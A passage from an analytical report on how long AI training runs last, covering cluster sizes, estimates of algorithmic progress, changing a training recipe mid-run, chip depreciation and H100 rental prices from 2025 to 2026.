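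The critics also found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar. They charged every run the full purchase price of its chips, so doubling a run's length automatically doubled its compute per dollar. They acknowledged that the correlation was unsurprising, but still took it as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer.

They were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it would not in future. They still found its limits plausible. By rough extrapolation, they estimated that the longest run of 2030 would last 6.6 months.

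Jaime Sevilla, lead author on the original analysis, replied that a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. He added newer data showing that run lengths among notable models had grown by around 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, a run of 90 days, the length of Llama 3's, would grow to about nine months by 2030. The two positions are compatible because the critics' evidence mainly concerns the run lengths developers choose, while Sevilla's claim concerns the upper limit.

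### From 25,000 chips to one

The table below gives the chips, days and chip-hours for a range of runs. Some of the figures need explanation.

The figures for GPT-4 come from leaked data that SemiAnalysis analyzed, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. For Llama 3, the number of chips comes from Meta's report and the 90-day duration from EPRI. The lower chip-hour figure is calculated from the compute budget and utilization, while the higher one assumes that all 16,384 chips were in use throughout the run.

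MAI-Base-1 underlies *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 reasoning model. Microsoft AI reports 90% goodput and 51 hours of overhead, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or 21 days. The compute identity gives a similar result, since processing 30 trillion tokens with 35 billion active parameters at 20% utilization would take about 18 days without interruptions.

Apertus is an open model built by Swiss public institutions. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 chips. Using all 4,096 for three months would have taken almost 9 million GPU-hours, so the average was probably closer to 2,800 chips. The developers' own report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips once the system is working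 properly. Its count of 6 million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems.

The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the first version. Its training phases add up to 867 hours. The number of chips seems to have varied, since the reported speeds imply fewer chip-hours than 2,048 chips would have supplied in 867 hours.

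*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline for an open model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the main phase of learning from text, ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024. Two more short stages brought the total to about 47 days. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) separately reports 1.05 million GPU-hours for pretraining, which fits this timeline well.

*Stronger Together* (2023) lists 384 A100 GPUs for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, with 32 more in reserve. The run length in the table is calculated from BLOOM's 176 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, assuming 40% utilization and no interruptions. The real run probably took longer. The figures for Llama 2 come from Epoch AI, and those for a smaller European model come from *EngGPT2* (2026).

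| Model | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Basis for the number of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 | 54–60 million | leaked data |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 H100s | 90 | 26–35 million | EPRI |
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200s | 21 | 4.2 million | calculated from goodput |
| Apertus 70B | up to 4,096 GH200s | about 90 | over 6 million | developer |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | up to 2,048 GH200s | 36 | 1.3–1.8 million | developer |
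| Olmo 3 32B | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 47 | 1.05 million | developer |
| Llama 2 70B | about 1,000 A100s | 72 | 1.7 million | Epoch AI |
| EngGPT2, main phase | up to 512 A100s | 23 | 0.23 million | developer |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | about 90 | 0.8 million | calculated, without stops |
| Pythia-1B, original run | 64 GPUs | 3 | 4,600 | published run |
| Pythia-1B | 4 A100s | 18 | 1,700 | speed test |
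| Pythia-1B | 2 RTX 3090s | 109 | 5,200 | speed test |
| Pythia-1B | 1 A100 | 72 | 1,700 | speed test |

Chip-hours in different rows are not directly comparable because the chips differ in speed. At peak 16-bit speed, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, a GH200 is about as fast, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast.

From GPT-4 down to BLOOM, the number of chips varies by a factor of 65, while the number of days varies by a factor of less than five. Developers with small clusters have mostly trained smaller models on less data instead of training for much longer. The only entry in the table that combines a small cluster with a long run is Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and nobody completed its training on that cluster.

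The Pythia figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of what university researchers could train with the hardware they have. The study kept the original recipe and batch size, timed a few training steps on each set of chips using randomly generated data, and scaled those times up to a full run. One A100 would need 72 days, two would need 36, four 18 and eight 9, so each doubling of chips halved the time at this scale. The original run used more chip-hours because its software was less efficient. With default settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days instead of 18.

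Using fewer chips for longer became less efficient when the model no longer fitted comfortably in memory. A larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, could not run on a single A100. Training it would take 488 days on two A100s and 77 days on eight, so using two would take 58% more chip-hours for the same result. These figures come from speed tests and leave out breakdowns, which a 488-day run would almost certainly have.

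Training Olmo 3, a more capable model, took 1.05 million chip-hours. At the same speed per chip, about 120 H100s running without a break could have done this in a year. The actual run used an estimated 1,423 megawatt-hours of data center energy over 47 days, an average of about 1.3 megawatts. Spread over a year, the same energy would average about 160 kilowatts.

### How developers choose the length

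Few developers have explained their choice of run length. The critics emailed many AI researchers in 2023, and most did not reply or could not disclose anything. Their main informants were members of the online community around EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models. These members said researchers do not plan around future hardware or algorithms because both are too hard to predict. They also claimed OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. That claim is weaker evidence than their account of their own practice, because they were outsiders to OpenAI.

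More recent accounts mostly concern deadlines and competing uses for the chips. Coles and colleagues describe how the operators of the Swiss supercomputer temporarily moved machines to the Apertus training run to meet release deadlines. The operators shortened the run by enlarging the cluster, which they could do because their system allowed them to reassign machines between scientific projects.

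After releasing the first version of Olmo 3, its developers also continued their best run of reinforcement learning (a later phase in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards) for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which produced Olmo 3.1. The first version could evidently still improve with more training, and a fairly small cluster was enough to provide it.

At the largest companies, a training run competes for chips with paying users and other research. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed the chips to serve its products and run experiments. Halving the cluster and doubling the time would have left more chips free during the run but delayed the model by three months.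 OpenAI was under strong pressure to release something better by the summer, and according to Epoch AI it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

Microsoft AI first estimated how much compute the model would need, using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its compute), the available data and the efficiency of earlier runs. It then planned the chips, power and cooling to supply that compute. It also doubled the cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips over successive versions of the model. For developers like these, a longer run matters mainly because it delays the release and everything that depends on it.

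University researchers face a different limit because they share their small clusters and cannot hold even four GPUs for a year. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and a better-equipped one could keep them for weeks. Waiting times were long, 41% had no way to combine several machines, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% reported pretraining models, all below one billion parameters. Their experience is weak evidence about what an actor with sole use of a few hundred chips could do.

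### Runs missing from the record

Developers chose the lengths of past runs under their own deadlines, budgets and access to chips. These runs show no sign of a technical barrier at six months. Falcon-180B, the longest disclosed run among recent large models according to EPRI, took 180 days, the same as the longest run in the 2023 dataset. But a few runs of that length are weak evidence about a two-year run, since problems such as worn-out hardware could take longer to appear.

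Most developers do not publish enough to place their runs in a table. Epoch AI's database has a training time for 558 of its 3,731 models (15%) and a chip count for 23%. The gaps are probably not random, because public institutions and developers of open models often publish detailed reports, while companies with the largest clusters have commercial reasons to keep theirs private. The four run lengths known from 2026, for MAI-Base-1, Apertus 1.5, EngGPT2 and Beam, are between 21 and 36 days. MAI-Base-1, for example, used only about an eightieth of Grok 4's compute, so these runs don't show that the frontier trend has reversed.

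The recorded lengths also measure different things. Epoch AI's training times include every phase, including reinforcement learning, so a recorded run can get longer even if pretraining does not. Counting the other phases lengthens Olmo 3's run from 47 days to 56. EPRI's estimate of around 120 days for Grok 3 is even less exact, because it counts from when xAI's Memphis cluster was online to the end of pretraining. If 100,000 H100s had trained the model throughout that period, they would have supplied 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the larger Grok 4. The run was probably shorter, or did not use all the chips all the time.

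Only finished models appear in the record. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) states that its GPU-hours cover the released model and its direct predecessors, but not tests, discarded runs or retries. Long runs are particularly likely to be missing, because they have more time to break down or fall behind a competitor before release. Runs still in progress are also missing, so a two-year run that started in early 2026 could not appear in any dataset before 2028.

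A record of final runs also leaves out the work that came before them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* estimates that developing the Olmo 3 models emitted 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, of which the final training runs caused 647 tonnes, or 15%. The total includes experiments, data generation and hardware manufacturing. Epoch AI checked the accounts of two Chinese developers for signs that companies following others' work need fewer experiments. MiniMax devoted a higher share of its research compute to final training runs, as expected if that were true, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive because there are so few companies to compare.

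The trend of 1.4-fold a year also excludes small sites, because it covers only the five largest models at each release date. A copy of GPT-4 trained for two years on a few thousand chips would not be in that sample, even if its developer published every detail. The trend is evidence about developers who train for longer than they used to but still compete on release dates.

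## Measured algorithmic progress and changes made during a run

A developer that never updates its methods during a two-year training run finishes with methods that are two years old. How much this matters depends on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The calculations of run length so far have mostly used a threefold fall each year. Published estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

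### Where the threefold estimate comes from

The figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, each measuring how well a model predicts the words in a standard collection of text. They fitted an equation in which the result depends on the model's size, its training data and its date. Any improvement that size and data cannot explain counts as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year that is usually rounded to three.

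The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a web summary of the research, puts the halving time between 5 and 14 months, close to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range of twofold to sixfold a year. The published paper has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Policy analysts often use the central figure on its own. For instance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) infers that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

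Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, reviews its weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower.

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain to a full year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

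With more models, the line method still gives high estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a 16- to 60-fold fall per year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes gains from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models that took different tests on a single scale, also finds faster progress than earlier work. Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

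### Estimates from prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running models on standard tests and found that the price of achieving a given score had fallen five- to tenfold a year since April 2024. Some of that fall could be due to competition reducing profit margins, so they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

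The agreement with Ho and colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price data concern the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, but someone still has to train the larger model first.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools the price-based estimate with three training-based estimates and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. If hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, as in the 2025 update of the run-length model, the optimal run length is 9.8 months at the pooled estimate, 17 months at the low end of the range and 5 months at the high end.

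### Gains that depend on scale

At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern language model, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

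They then trained models of several sizes and found much of the missing gain in the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, the Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. A correction to the balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted from 2022, contributes a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

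Scale here means the compute budget, not the size of the cluster. A two-year run on 2,000 H100s and a three-month run on 16,000 both use 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so the Transformer helps both equally. The finding matters more for an actor deciding whether to wait, because much of the measured progress came from developers using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. An actor whose target stays fixed gains only from methods that appear during the wait, so the threefold rate may overstate the benefit of waiting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms don't help a developer who lacks the compute to exploit them.

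There is little evidence for this at large scales. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions rest on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

Two other studies of small models also found slow progress. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyzed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the data and model size fixed, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. A rough allowance for better data raised the estimate to 2.2-fold a year.

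In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired typical public model recipes with typical public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlap, so adopting both made training only about 15 times as efficient, which is a 1.57-fold gain per year. Patel and Han warn that many changes to model design, such as those that keep training stable, only help in larger models. Careful data filtering may matter less in larger models.

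### Byrnes's critique and the replies

The most skeptical account is Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes, who admits he has no experience training language models, argues that apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year.

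Byrnes imagines that developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the scale. The Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and the method of Ho and colleagues would have recorded years of algorithmic progress although nobody had improved an algorithm. One commenter doubted this because the dataset includes models with similar compute from different years, and comparing them should in principle show whether the later ones were better. The commenter conceded that compute and date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

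Other readers thought the essay relied too heavily on the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments had left out, including an optimizer said to double efficiency by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that the paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023 and left out later inventions on purpose. Byrnes had originally estimated the gain at three- to fivefold and raised it to tenfold after these comments.

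Another objection is that gains from reinforcement learning should count as algorithmic progress. Reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one that has only had pretraining, so it saves compute even if the core algorithm stays the same. Byrnes agrees that such gains are important but puts them in a separate category. The objection seems right for an actor that wants a particular capability, since any method that reaches it with less compute will do.

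The essay's GPT-2 example shows how much the definition of algorithmic progress matters. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent replication called nanochat matches it for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster software and eightfold from better data. Excluding the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, well above the 30% for core algorithms alone.

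### The cost of a frozen recipe

If a developer changes nothing during a run, its recipe falls further behind the newest one every month. The table gives the compute the old recipe needs at the end of the run, as a multiple of what the newest recipe would need. The last column gives the optimal run length if hardware improves 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Optimal run length |
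|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Byrnes, core algorithms) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 months |
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 months |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 3 | 9 | 8.6 months |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 6 | 36 | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess, all training) | 1.8 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 months |

The choice of estimate hardly matters for a three-month run, but it determines whether a two-year run makes sense. Suppose an actor already owns 2,000 H100s and wants to do the example run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 24 months. If progress is threefold a year, the actor could leave the chips idle for 20 months, train for less than four months with the newer algorithms, and finish at the same time. If progress is 1.57-fold a year, waiting would delay the finish, so the actor should start at once.

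Which rate applies depends on what the actor can use. An actor that copies a published recipe and trains only on public text is probably nearer the low estimates. One that can also adopt new post-training methods and learn from a stronger model's outputs (distillation) may see much faster progress. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities while using 3% as much training compute.

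A single company can also progress much faster than the industry average. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the coding-model developer Magic reported that its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. It said it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one fiftieth of the compute, measured by how well each model predicted text outside Magic's training data, such as private code. The reported advantage varied by subject, from 21-fold on math papers to 120-fold on computer science papers.

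This is the company's own result, and its post lists the kinds of changes behind the gain (architecture, optimizer, training objective and data selection) but not in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Magic also reports a 24-fold improvement between its July and September 2026 versions, so a long run started with the July recipe would have been badly out of date within two months. Magic instead trains a new full-scale model every few months. It tests each proposed change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, because many tricks that help tiny models don't help large ones.

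### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The best-documented attempt to keep improving a model during a long run is OpenAI Five, a system for playing Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single run that lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. The system trained for 180 days of those ten months, and restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest. It used 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7×10²² FLOP, and beat the world champions in April 2019.

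OpenAI's engineers kept changing the training setup during the run. They found better reward signals and network designs, added parts of the game that the first version had left out, and had to keep up with the game's updates. Restarting training after each change would have taken too long, so they developed a set of techniques they called surgery. In the simplest case, they built a new network with more inputs or larger layers, set its parameters so that it behaved exactly like the old one, and continued training. When an exact match was impossible, they used an approximate one.

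They performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. One successful surgery moved the system to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. By a naive calculation, training from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

Afterwards OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final setup. This took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about 20% of the original compute. (The paper also gives start and end dates less than four weeks apart, which conflicts with the two-month figure.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The original model, which had undergone surgery, had plateaued at a lower skill level.

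Berner and colleagues conclude that surgery is worthwhile while a team is still working out the task and the training setup. Surgery also meant they always had a strong player to test new ideas on. They see little need for it if the final setup is known from the start. They could not have run Rerun first, because its recipe came from ten months of work on OpenAI Five.

A racing developer is in much the same position as the OpenAI Five team, since nobody can give it the final recipe in advance. A fixed-capability actor with a published recipe can go straight to the equivalent of Rerun. If a much better recipe appears halfway through that actor's run, the Rerun result favors starting again over patching the old model. The result is only suggestive for language models, because OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters and learned by playing against itself, and part of Rerun's saving came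 from avoiding changes in the game rather than from better algorithms.

### Runs without a fixed end

For years, most developers of language models had to decide the length of a run before it started because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In the usual "cosine" schedule, the rate rises quickly and then falls along a smooth curve, typically to 10% of its peak. The model performs best if the curve ends exactly when training does. If training continues past that point, the rate is too low for the model to learn much more, but raising it again disrupts the model and can make it forget things.

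Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, tested an alternative to the cosine schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it to zero in a short final phase, the cooldown. With a 210-million-parameter model, this matched the cosine schedule almost perfectly for different run lengths. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 on standard tests with a cooldown and 46.3 with the cosine schedule. The two methods also gave similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only in a short run.

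The benefit of a longer cooldown levels off at about 20% of the training steps, and in a long run a 5% cooldown nearly matched the cosine schedule. A developer can therefore train at a constant learning rate for as long as it likes, then produce a finished model by applying a cooldown to a copy of the latest checkpoint. It can then resume training from the original checkpoint.

For a small site, this removes much of the risk of committing to an end date. An operator planning a two-year run could stop after 14 months if the model was already good enough, or extend the run if it was not. However, the cluster has to pause the main run to produce each intermediate model. After 12 months at a constant learning rate, a cooldown that makes up 10% of the total steps takes another 1.3 months.

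### What can change midway

Being able to change a run's end date does not update an outdated training recipe. Developers can easily replace some parts of the recipe during the run, but others are built into the model's parameters.

Training data is the easiest thing to change during a run, because the model takes in a new batch at every step and the operator can switch to a better dataset from one day to the next. Developers already often switch to a different mix of text during the cooldown. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data also helped older model designs, and adding the separate effects of data and design explained 88% of the variation in test scores. An operator with an old design could therefore probably still benefit from new data. But Patel and Han trained every model on one dataset from beginning to end, whereas data that arrives halfway through a run can improve only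 the second half.

Post-training comes last, so an operator can choose post-training methods after pretraining has finished and use ones as new as anyone else's. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques are worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and that the first reasoning models gained about tenfold on some tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

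Post-training can also be quick. Magic's largest model passed 90% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. At the same computing speed, a cluster that had spent two years on pretraining would finish that share in about a day and a half. Leading developers probably use far more, and Magic's model still trailed the best models on a harder private test. Still, a developer can repeatedly apply new post-training to the same base model without another long run. Olmo 3.1 was produced in a similar way, by extending Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

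An operator can also switch to faster software at any point in a run just by restarting from a checkpoint, because the software speeds up the chips' arithmetic without changing the model. The potential gain is smaller, since utilization cannot exceed 100%. Gundlach attributes a factor of only about 1.1 in the NanoGPT speedrun between 2024 and 2026 to faster software, although the competition began with well-optimized code.

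The architecture is much harder to change. Training fits every parameter to a particular arrangement of layers, and most of those values would be meaningless in a different arrangement. Surgery can widen a layer or add an input, but no known comparable operation can turn a trained LSTM into a Transformer.

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, raises a similar problem. The model has learned what each token in a fixed list means, so a new list would force it to relearn its inputs and outputs. But keeping an old tokenizer probably forgoes only a small gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate, which they consider highly uncertain, that better tokenizers reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.68. Byrnes thinks the real gain is smaller.

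Being able to update a run makes long runs more attractive. If a developer bought its chips once but could adopt every new method immediately and at no cost, the optimal run length at threefold progress would be 17 months instead of 8.6. It would be 21 months at twofold progress and 13 months at sixfold. An actor that already owned its chips would have no reason to wait.

Real runs fall somewhere between a frozen recipe and this ideal. In Patel and Han's small models, the model recipe improved by only 1.24-fold a year, so keeping it for two years would forgo about a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, compared with a 9-fold gain if the whole recipe were frozen and progress were threefold a year. A particular run could forgo more than this average, because the largest gains in architecture have come from rare jumps. If an architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved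 on its predecessors appeared during a two-year run, new data and post-training would probably not be enough to keep the old model competitive.

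## Chip ageing, prices and the cost of occupying a cluster

A long run commits its operator to the chips it started with, as well as the methods. People may call an old chip obsolete because it is wearing out, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, or because it has lost its resale value. These changes happen at very different speeds.

### Physical wear and time in frontier training

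Most chips would outlast even a four-year run. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that cloud companies kept Nvidia's K80, V100 and P100 in service for about seven, eight and nine years after launch, and that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. Some chips fail early, but operators of one American research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of their A100s and H100s a year.

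Developers stop training their largest models on a chip long before it wears out. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute. The median was 3.9 years for the V100 and newer chips (range 2.3 to 4.5) and 2.6 years for older chips.

The newer group contains only five chip designs. Epoch AI also left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. This exclusion probably biases the median downward, since the chips that are used longest are the most likely to still be in use.

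A 24-month run on newly released chips would end well within 3.9 years. But the average run in the 2023 critique of the optimal run length used a chip that was already 2.5 years old. After two more years, that chip would be 4.5 years old, which is the longest any chip in the sample stayed in frontier use.

This limit has more to do with competition than with what the chips can do. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a cluster of fixed size is soon small compared with new ones. An actor with a fixed target can ignore this growth. Among all notable models, not just the largest, one chip design was still in use for training 6.5 years after its release.

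### Falling behind in work per watt

An H100 is as fast after two years as on its first day, but at the rates given earlier, a new chip would by then do about twice as much work per dollar and 2 to 2.4 times as much per watt.

For an operator that is short of money, the gap in efficiency costs little. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that energy averaged 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost of frontier runs. An H100 needs about 1.9 kilowatts with its share of cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 15 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs $2 to $4, so halving the electricity bill would save about 8 cents an hour.

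An operator that is short of power loses more. If it keeps 2,000 H100s on a 3.9-megawatt connection instead of switching to the newer chips, it gives up more than a third of the computing the site could do.

### Company accounts and the dispute over them

Most of the public argument about ageing chips concerns depreciation, the accounting method that spreads the cost of a machine over its expected useful life. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to a company's expenses if it is expected to last four years, and $5,000 a year if it is expected to last eight. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists the useful lives that companies assume for their servers: six years at Microsoft, Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave, five and a half at Meta, and five for part of Amazon's fleet.

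These lives used to be three or four years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of stretching them to inflate profits, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thinks AI chips have an economic life of two to three years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts it at one to three years.

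Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded. Accounting rules define a useful life as the period for which a particular company plans to use a machine, so two companies can assign different lives to the same chip and both be right. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected sale price before spreading the cost over those years. A company that sets lives too long eventually has to record a visible loss. When Amazon shortened some of its server lives in early 2025, it also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta lengthened its server lives in the same reporting season.

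Part of the disagreement is about which value to measure. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes four: what a company paid for a chip, what the chip earns inside the company, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same computing capability would cost today. A chip that still works well may have lost most of its value as measured by the current cost of equivalent computing, while still earning the company nearly as much as it did when new.

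### The amortization formula

Cottier and colleagues needed to know how much of a cluster's cost to charge to a single training run. They assumed that a chip loses value as fast as new chips improve in speed per dollar, which they took to be 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 1.38-fold, a year. The share of value left after t years is then

10^(−0.14 × t)

This gives about 72% after one year and 52% after two. The cost of a run of T years on N chips is the value the chips lose while it lasts:

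cost = N × value per chip at the start × (1 − 10^(−0.14 × T))

Occupying the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost far less than buying it. The hardware's purchase price was about $800 million. The A100s had been available for almost two years when training began, so by the formula they had already lost over 40% of their value. A run of about 95 days used up 8% of the remaining value, or roughly $37 million. Adding energy brings the total to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

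Second-hand prices can test the formula. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded chips, collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the A100 had fallen 84% to $1,900, and the V100 had fallen 99.4% to $60. The H100, by contrast, has kept nearly 80% of its original value after four years, according to *The useful lives of machines*, from Blockworks' financial newsletter.

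| Chip | Age | Value left, market | Value left, formula | Value left, six-year depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 4 years | almost 80% | 28% | 33% |
| A100 (40 GB) | 5.8 years | 16% | 15% | 3% |
| V100 (16 GB) | 7.8 years | 0.6% | 8% | 0% |

The formula fits the A100 almost exactly, overvalues the V100 and badly undervalues the H100. This may be because chips lose value slowly at first and then faster, as *DumpsterCluster* finds in its own data, or because the H100's price reflects the 2026 shortage. The used market is also thin, so a few sales can move the price.

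### Rental prices during a shortage

Rents are easier to observe than resale prices, but they vary widely over time. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cited a 70% fall in H100 rents from their peak as a sign of weak demand for older chips. Rents then rose again, and *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported a 22% increase in a single month, using data from the trading platform Ornn.

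Rental prices also depend on the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed deals with advertised rates from the same month, which were 29% higher.

| Date | H100, dollars per hour | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | over 8.00 | rental rates | Princeton CITP |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | one-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
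| December 2025 | 2.10 | rental rates | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | one-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | 2.69 | cloud rental | 정 |
| September 2026 | 3.28 | cloud rental | 정 |
| October 2026 | 2.74 | completed deals | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | 3.53 | median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

The apparent fall in H100 rents from September to October may only reflect a change in how they were measured. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents were rising again in late November and put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour.

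According to SemiAnalysis, the shortage supported the price of old chips. Demand for AI services jumped, and more expensive memory raised the price of new servers so much that some cloud companies postponed their orders. Customers who could not get new chips turned to H100s. AI labs renewed their H100 contracts, some at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those chips off the market.

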